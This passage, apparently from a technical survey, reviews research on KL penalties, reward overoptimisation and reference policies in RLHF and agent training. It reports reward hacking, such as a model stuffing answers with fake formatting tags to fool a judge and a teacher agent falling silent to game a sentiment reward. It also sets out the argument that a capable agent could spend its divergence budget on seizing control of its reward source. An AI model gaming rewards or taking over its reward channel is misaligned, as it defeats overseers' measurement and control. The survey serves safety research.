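Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the safe divergence depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that no policy trained on M comparisons with a KL budget of K can raise expected true reward by more than

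σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further can't help, because the comparisons hold no more information about which responses are best. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the largest possible gain by only 37 per cent.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The best true reward rose in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, barely more than the 99.0 per cent explained by log M, but it did significantly better for the larger proxies. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and reinforcement learning would probably need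 more divergence for the same gain.

This theorem predicts that true reward will level off, but it doesn't explain why true reward falls. Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall either. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, part of every increase in proxy reward is real, and that part is half when quality and error have equal variance. True reward would then rise more slowly than proxy reward but would never fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors in their proxies were of another kind.

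### Rare responses with enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often very large errors occur in the proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normal or exponential distribution.

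Suppose the probability of an error above t is t^(−2) under the reference policy. An error above 1,000,000 then has a probability of 10^(−12). If a new policy raises this to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before, its expected proxy reward rises by at least 1,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^(−12)) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.020 nats

At β = 1, the policy gains at least 1,000 in proxy reward and incurs a KL penalty of 0.02. Its true reward hardly changes, because 999 of every 1,000 responses come from the old distribution.

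The model can get the same gain with less divergence by going further into the tail. Producing errors above 10^12 with a probability of one in a billion also adds at least 1,000 to the expected reward, at a divergence of about 0.00000003 nats. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any level of expected proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds that level while staying within the limit. They extend the proof to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. When the reward is heavy-tailed in this way, the Z in the exponential-tilt formula is infinite, so no optimal policy exists at any β.

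Lighter tails block this because extreme errors are so much rarer under the reference policy.

| Distribution of the error | KL divergence needed to give errors above 1,000,000 a probability of 0.001 | Least KL divergence needed to raise the average error by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail of t^(−2) | 0.02 nats | As close to zero as the model likes |
| Exponential, mean 1 | About 1,000 nats | 993 nats |
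| Normal, standard deviation 1 | About 500 million nats | 500,000 nats |

With an exponential tail, the reward and the divergence grow in proportion, so a fixed KL budget always limits the damage. A penalty limits it only if β is larger than the exponential's mean, which is 1 here. With a smaller β, each extra nat of divergence adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. With a normal distribution, the divergence grows with the square of the gain, so any positive β eventually makes the penalty outweigh the gain.

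Kwa and colleagues show that if the error X is also independent of the true reward V, weakening the penalty makes true reward rise without limit, as long as true reward has no maximum. This happens because the tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and under independence the second factor doesn't affect the average of V. The policy therefore selects for quality as strongly as it would with a perfect reward, although some of its KL divergence comes from favoring responses with high error.

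Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, which are closer to what a real policy would produce.

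Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The researchers also measured the proxy reward rather than its error, so the error could still be heavy-tailed, though that would be unusual with a light-tailed reward.

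Training may produce heavy tails in the reward distribution that ordinary samples don't show. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to attack a reward model by choosing tokens directly. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the tails of the reward distribution grew heavier than those of a normal distribution, and true reward rose sharply and then collapsed.

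Designers can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can distort the goal when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Errors close to the reference policy

If most reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error is a poor explanation for the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that a response's error and its quality are not independent, and that responses with large errors tend to be bad.

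In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy measures quality exactly, except for responses within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, yet a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling response with a large error than from an exceptional response. A policy that selects ever higher scores therefore ends up with responses whose quality is at most 1, although much better ones exist.

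A KL penalty limits how strongly the policy optimises the proxy, but it doesn't change which responses the proxy scores highest, so the policy is still optimising the wrong objective. If a reward model always scores longer answers higher, even a small move away from the reference policy will lengthen them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that policies relied more on simple features such as length when the KL budget was tighter or the model was smaller. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop overoptimisation.

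Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) make this objection in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and change the reward instead. They assume that the proxy's scores for a prompt may be wrong by a total of up to δ. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the same corrected scores.

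Suppose two responses have proxy rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and δ is 0.5. Ordinary training without a penalty would always produce the first response. The regret method would produce it 60 per cent of the time, because the error could easily reverse the ranking. At δ = 0.1 the regret method would always produce the first response, and as δ grows it approaches an even split. A more common robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward, would already split evenly at δ = 0.5, regardless of the proxy's ranking.

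In the researchers' experiments, true reward peaked at 1.43 under the regret method, compared with 1.27 under GRPO, 1.20 under PPO and 0.79 under the worst-case method. The true reward was again a model's score. Setting δ also requires some idea of how wrong the proxy is, and one version of the method uses KL divergence to estimate it.

Restriction can still be useful despite this objection. In all the curves that Gao and colleagues published, true reward rose at first, so the proxy was a fair guide for a while. The penalty's value depends on how long the proxy remains a fair guide, which designers can't tell from the proxy reward.

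### Resetting the reference policy

Gao and colleagues' results suggested that a KL penalty's weight matters only because it affects how far the policy can diverge from the reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the path training takes to a policy also matters. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, so each reset let the model move further from where it began.

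In theory, resetting should be equivalent to using a smaller β. Each round applies the exponential tilt again, so the optimum after i rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i. In practice, no fixed β tried on a one-billion-parameter model gave as much true reward as resetting did.

The table gives the percentage of summaries that the true reward model preferred to a reference summary.

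| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with a fixed reference policy | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Since the optimum is the same, the advantage must come from the training process. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the proxy reward around the policy. They argue that hacked rewards tend to lie on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy loses much of the reward, and that true quality changes more gradually. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward stopped improving. As it shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, and the proxy predicted the true model's preferences more accurately. Resetting before the reward levels off would therefore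 lose much of the benefit.

They then removed the KL penalty and penalised the size of the gradient directly. In one test, they trained models on school mathematics problems, and either an answer key or a small language model judged the answers. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Model size | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
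| Answer key | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer key | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger model solved 37.5 per cent of the problems before training. After training with the judge and no KL penalty, its accuracy collapsed to 1.9 per cent. In a similar run, the smaller model filled its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge. Adding the KL penalty prevented the collapse and left the larger model well above its starting accuracy, which is strong evidence that such penalties can work. When the models were trained with an answer key, which is much harder to fool, the same penalty did not help and held the smaller model back.

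The gradient penalty also beat the KL penalty on general instructions, by 59.2 per cent to 52.8 per cent in preference tests of a three-billion-parameter model. The same language model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so this test can't reveal errors in that model's judgements. The theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly holds for text. A proxy reward could also be flat across a broad region of wrong answers, and a gradient penalty would then lead the model into that region.

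### When a small divergence hides a large loss

The usual penalty, reverse KL, only weakly penalizes a model for dropping behaviors of the reference policy. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in mathematical reasoning. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model until its accuracy on competition problems peaked, made that version the reference policy, and continued training with penalties of different strengths.

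Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the competition problems began to fall immediately, even though the model kept improving on its training problems. Penalties of up to β = 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable, but the model stopped improving.

After 100 further steps, a larger β had greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence, but the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, remained much larger. Suppose a reference policy uses ten methods equally often, and after training the policy uses one method nearly always and each of the others with probability one in a million. The reverse divergence is only 2.3 nats, but the forward divergence is 10.1. A designer who watches only the reverse divergence could miss that the policy has almost stopped using nine of the ten methods.

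The ARMOR paper attributes the failure to reverse KL's tendency to settle on a few kinds of answer. The asymmetry fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since the penalised optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratios between equally rewarded answers, and the loss may come from the training process instead. This failure also differs from ordinary reward hacking, because correct answers earned the same reward on training and test problems. The model had learned patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones.

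The paper's remedy is to add one correct response from the reference policy to every group of responses the model learns from, and to optimise a mixture of the reference policy and the model's own policy. This keeps older methods in the training data, whereas a KL penalty would only discourage new ones. The change allowed accuracy to keep rising over longer training.

### Comparing states instead of actions

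KL penalties normally compare the probabilities of actions. In a task with many steps, two policies can choose similar actions at each step and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated controller that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its proxy reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The trained controller was slightly more likely than the reference policy to give a little less insulin, and over time its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

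Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state or state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, measured over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. Cars trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

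Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of the difference between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at χ² = 1.44 must gain at least 0.35 of true reward. At χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee of this kind in general.

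The researchers tested penalties in five environments, with five random seeds each. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) at the best weight for each penalty.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
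| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy. The ordinary KL penalty, which compares only actions, prevented nearly all of that harm, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it also prevented almost any improvement. Comparing the states the policies visit as well gave the glucose controller most of the improvement it would have gained from training on the true reward. In RLHF a whole response counts as one action, so comparing states is the same as comparing actions, and the penalties differ only in using χ² or KL. The gap of 0.13 between their RLHF results is smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

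These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because choosing the best weight required the true reward, which designers who rely on a proxy do not have.

### Chi-squared and other distances

Laidlaw and colleagues made two changes that solve different problems. Comparing states instead of actions detects small changes in action that lead to new states. Replacing KL with χ² penalizes very rare outcomes more heavily. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem applies to KL divergence whether it compares actions or states.

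The χ² divergence is the trained policy's average of π/π_ref, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, and that logarithm is only 1.5 times as large for an outcome that has become a billion times more likely as for one that has become a million times more likely. Suppose the probability of an error above t is t^(−3) under the reference policy, and the trained policy gives errors above 1,000,000 a probability of 0.001. The KL divergence is then about 0.03 nats, while the square root of χ² is about one million.

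This helps because no policy can change a quantity's average by more than σ·√χ², where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy. If the penalty on √χ² has a weight above the error's standard deviation, a policy that increases only the error loses more to the penalty than it gains in reward. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee when the error is heavy-tailed. The χ² guarantee does not apply when the standard deviation is infinite, as in the earlier example with a tail of t^(−2).

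Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* for models that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They show that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting responses that the data barely cover. Their method adds a χ² term to the penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train on comparisons without a reward model. They prove that the method needs enough data only about the responses of the policy it is compared with, not about every response a model might give.

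Related distances have some of the same benefit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tested Rényi divergences, a family that also gives more weight to large probability ratios. In the experiment where the KL-penalised model collapsed, true reward under these penalties usually rose and then levelled off. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead compares responses by their representation inside the reward model, so harmless changes of wording need not count as departures.

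Even a stronger penalty depends on an accurate estimate of the distance between the two policies. Occupancy measures are too complex to calculate exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and used its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that this network was undertrained. The learned policy still visited states that the reference policy never reached, where the true reward could be anything. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits.

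Liu and colleagues also replaced the fixed proxy with the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation, r, with that proxy. Their policies scored higher than the original method's on these worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. The method still needs a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, their better-trained network detected no unfamiliar states, which could mean that the policies never reached any or that the network missed them.

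## How much can an agent do within a fixed KL budget?

Even with an exact measure of the distance between two policies, designers would have to decide how much to allow. Within a KL budget of b nats, an agent can make an event certain if the reference policy causes it at least once in e^b episodes. At 10 nats, that is once in about 22,000. The budget limits how probable the agent can make rarer events, but this limit tightens slowly as the events become rarer. The budget is also measured from the reference policy, which may be a poor guide to what the designers trust.

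### What a budget guarantees

Suppose an event has probability p under the reference policy and probability q under a trained policy within b nats of it. An observer who learns only whether the event happened has less evidence about which policy was acting than one who sees the whole episode. The divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions therefore can't exceed b:

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ b

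The left side is at least q·ln(1/p) minus the entropy of a choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. That entropy is at most ln 2, so

q ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a more general version with the same two steps. With a budget of 10 nats and an event of probability one in a billion, the bound is 10.69/20.72, or about 52 per cent.

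| Probability under the reference policy | Limit at 1 nat (%) | Limit at 10 nats (%) | Limit at 20 nats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 25 | none | none |
| One in a million | 12 | 77 | none |
| One in a billion | 8 | 52 | 99.9 |
| One in a trillion | 6 | 39 | 75 |
| One in 10^100 | 0.7 | 5 | 9 |

The 52 per cent is almost exactly the most an agent could achieve. The formula is looser for small budgets. At 0.1 nats, it gives an upper limit of 3.8 per cent on the probability of what was a one-in-a-billion event, while the true maximum is about 0.7 per cent.

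To hold an event below 1 per cent with a budget of 10 nats, the formula requires a reference probability below about 10^(−464). If a disaster takes 200 separate steps, and the reference policy takes each one independently with probability 1 in 100, the disaster has a reference probability of 10^(−400), and the budget limits its probability under the trained policy to about 1.2 per cent. But if the first step makes all the others likely, the reference probability is close to 1 in 100 and the budget offers no protection. An event that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite.

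A low probability of harm also doesn't guarantee a low expected harm if the harm has no upper limit, as with heavy-tailed reward errors. Quantilization, a related method, is much stricter about rare events because it limits the probability ratio itself instead of its average logarithm.

A KL penalty with coefficient β implies a KL budget even if the designer doesn't set one. At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed the gain in proxy reward, because otherwise the agent would do better by copying the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. Designers can also choose a target divergence and adjust β during training to meet it, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

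### When the reference policy is an imitation

Designers often want to keep an agent close to a trusted policy, such as the conduct of careful people. They can't calculate the probability that a person would take each action, so they use a model trained to predict people instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this substitution can undo the protection.

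Training a model to predict people keeps KL(trusted ‖ model) small, and a KL budget keeps KL(agent ‖ model) small. Keeping both small doesn't limit KL(agent ‖ trusted), because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In the paper's example, the trusted policy never takes a certain action, while the model and the agent both take it 5 per cent of the time. The divergence from the model is zero for the agent and 0.05 nats for the trusted policy, but the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

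An agent that gains from a forbidden action can turn a tiny error in the model it is compared with into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the trusted policy never takes the action, but a model that imitates this policy gives it a probability of one in a million. The model's error is about 0.000001 nats, which hardly any test would detect. With a KL budget of 10 nats relative to the model, the agent can take the action about 76 per cent of the time.

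### Exploiting doubt about new situations

A better imitator might be expected to rule out such actions. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised one, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced its data and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. They suppose that it has watched trusted people act and must now predict what they would do next. The proof has four steps:

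1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions. Write a second program that copies it until some event happens for the first time, and from then on acts to obtain nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second program needs some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward function, the target level of reward and a search for suitable actions. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.
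3. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so data from before the event can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ·ln 2 nats over the rest of its lifetime.

The agent can copy the imitator until the event and save its whole KL budget for that moment. The maximum KL divergence doesn't depend on how carefully the imitated people behaved or how long the agent continues afterwards. Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous because the surest way for a very capable agent to get nearly maximal reward may be to take control of whatever supplies the reward, even if the people being imitated would never do that.

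The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe in practice. Ten nats covers a Δ of only 14 bits, which is very little for describing an event, a reward function and a search procedure. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee such a policy only for budgets of about 693 nats or more. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would reach that budget in 69,300 tokens.

### Why more data helps slowly

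More data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but in the theorem it helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. The agent then has to wait for an event with a longer description, which raises Δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

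The proof treats reaching each new time step as a new event. Step one trillion, for example, can be described as "10^12", while most numbers of that size need a much longer description. However much data the imitator has, some later step will have an unusually short description. That step may be too far off for any real agent to reach, so this result alone doesn't establish that a dangerous opportunity will arrive soon. Cohen and colleagues argue that new situations are common in practice anyway. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets, and their cars still encounter road conditions that the data don't contain.

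They also considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would let an agent take a disastrous action 1 per cent of the time even if the reference policy never took it. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely. They want to prevent this behaviour, which would occur even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

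### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the reference policy for the teacher. Each time the student replied, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode lasted 256 tokens.

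The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the agent never started to improve. So they built the budget into the network. For each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's output with Mixtral's prediction so that the token used that amount. The budget rose from zero to 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

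With 20 nats, the agent, as the teacher, learned to say nothing, and Mixtral, as the student, then said nothing either. The classifier treated an empty reply as neutral and gave it 0.5. Empty replies take few tokens, so the agent could fit many of them into an episode. Twenty empty replies earn 10, while eight delighted ones earn at most 8. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or reliably keep the conversation silent within its budget, but it used almost all of that budget trying to.

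Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added little further divergence. The policy in the theorem also diverges a lot at first, then behaves in ways the imitator predicts.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human behaviour behind Mixtral's training data, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

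They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First teacher judged better (%) | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7 | 14.3 |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points, so the larger budget clearly produced a worse and simpler teacher by this judge's standards.

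The evidence comes from one kind of conversation, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimised agent does, but it means the results don't show how often training leads to silence. Cohen and colleagues also say the experiment doesn't test the whole theory. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it was simple for other reasons, so the experiment can't confirm that highly rewarded strategies are generally simple. It does show a trained agent steering an imitator into a simple pattern that the imitator then continues.

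### Total divergence and divergence per token

Divergence adds up over the tokens of a text, so a fixed total allows a smaller average per token in a longer one. Cohen and colleagues tested whether longer episodes would therefore make the agent behave more like the reference policy. They continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total budgets, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Switching to empty replies uses divergence only once, and a longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from the switch.

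Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to consider the total divergence. Their own budgets were small by that measure. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text. Over 1,000 bytes, roughly the length of a 256-token episode, that would add up to about 277 nats. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently move a model much further than 20 nats without making it fall silent, so the total limits what the change could be but doesn't show whether it is harmful.

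An average KL can also fail to show where the important changes are. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics problems, the two versions gave almost the same predictions at more than 83 per cent of token positions in one model's answers and more than 98 per cent in another's. The differences were largest on average near the start of a response. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the original model's answers recovered the gains from training, and a similarly small number of substitutions in the other direction removed them. In these models the few changes that mattered improved the answers, but the average would be just as low if they had led to a worse strategy.

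### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead of the distance measure. Their alternative, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

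If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do, and an agent within the KL budget must do the same. However, the bound for rare events still applies, so the agent could have up to a 52 per cent chance of taking an action that the demonstrator takes once in a billion times.

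The drawback is that the imitator must sometimes stop and ask. The 2022 paper proves that the cube of its probability of asking, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected value. Requests must therefore become rarer, but they may never end. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would keep asking indefinitely.

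In a toy example, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models of the human agent, including the correct one. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left. A client wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help at about 4 per cent of the steps where there was a choice to make. The theorem's guarantee for this example is much weaker than that result. If all the models start with equal weight, its upper limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is around 10^50.

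Applying the method to a language model would be much harder. The set of models has to include the true demonstrator, and designers have to choose a threshold for which models count as plausible. A threshold that is too strict may exclude the true demonstrator, while one that is too lenient will keep models that disagree about almost everything, so the imitator will constantly ask for help. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experimental results for an agent regularised in this way. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic.

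The method also limits what an agent can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the method works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. The commenter argued that people might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria, even if they would never have taken some of the steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They aim for somewhat better than human performance without catastrophe, and say that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a more capable system.

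*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the agent's doubt about new situations as a warning signal, without a KL budget. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. It maximises its expected reward until its estimate of future reward falls to −1 or lower, and then hands control to a trusted mentor. With L = 999, a 1-in-500 chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

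A proof shows that for a large enough L, the reward-maximising part of the agent will never be the first to cause a given simple event. The L required doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, and the upper limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. The ideal agent isn't computable, and it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. It might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

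### When the reference policy is too certain

A reference policy can also have the opposite fault, too little variance. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained on a few expert demonstrations to predict an average action and a variance for each state. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted variance often fell almost to zero, although no data there justified such precise predictions.

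For actions with normal distributions, the KL divergence is

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

where μ and σ are the agent's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the reference policy's. If the means differ by 0.5 and the agent's variance is 0.01, a reference variance of 0.01 gives a divergence of 12.5 nats. Reducing the reference variance to 0.001 raises it to 128 nats. The penalty then pulls the agent strongly toward the reference policy's average action in just those states where that action is least reliable. The gradients can also become so large that training is unstable.

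Neither setting a minimum variance nor combining several networks solved the problem. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In a test where a simulated hand had to open a door, they gave every reference policy the same average actions and changed only the variances. The agents succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and later got worse when the variances came from neural networks, while success reached nearly 100 per cent with the Gaussian process.

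Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found a related problem in a small language model. They taught it to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Getting the sum right depended on a few tokens where the model had to handle a longer number than it had seen before. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model often began to get these tokens right, then started getting them wrong again. When the researchers reduced the penalty wherever the original model was uncertain, the model learned the longer sums much better. They tested this only on addition, with a model of 85 million parameters.

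Both remedies relax the penalty where the reference policy is uncertain, which is where Cohen and colleagues want it to be strict. Much of this disagreement comes from the difference in rewards. A reward for opening a door or getting a sum right is hard to earn in an unwanted way, so more freedom in unfamiliar states mostly helps the agent learn the task. With the sentiment reward, the same freedom would probably have let the teacher fall silent with an even smaller KL penalty.

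## What happens to these terms in the training of reasoning models?

Developers of reasoning models often train with neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. A program checks each answer, so the reward is hard to earn in unintended ways and developers have less need to keep the model near a reference policy. But without either term, a model usually loses most of its randomness early in training and then improves very little. A plain entropy bonus tends to either do nothing or ruin the model's output, so researchers have turned to narrower corrections. Where developers keep a KL penalty, its effect depends on how the training code estimates the divergence and whether it puts the estimate in the reward or the loss.

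### Learning from checkable answers

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual algorithm is GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes every token more probable in attempts with a positive advantage and less probable in attempts with a negative advantage. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

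With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This happens less than 1 per cent of the time on a problem the model solves in half its attempts, but 92 per cent of the time on one it solves in 99 per cent of them.

### Entropy collapse

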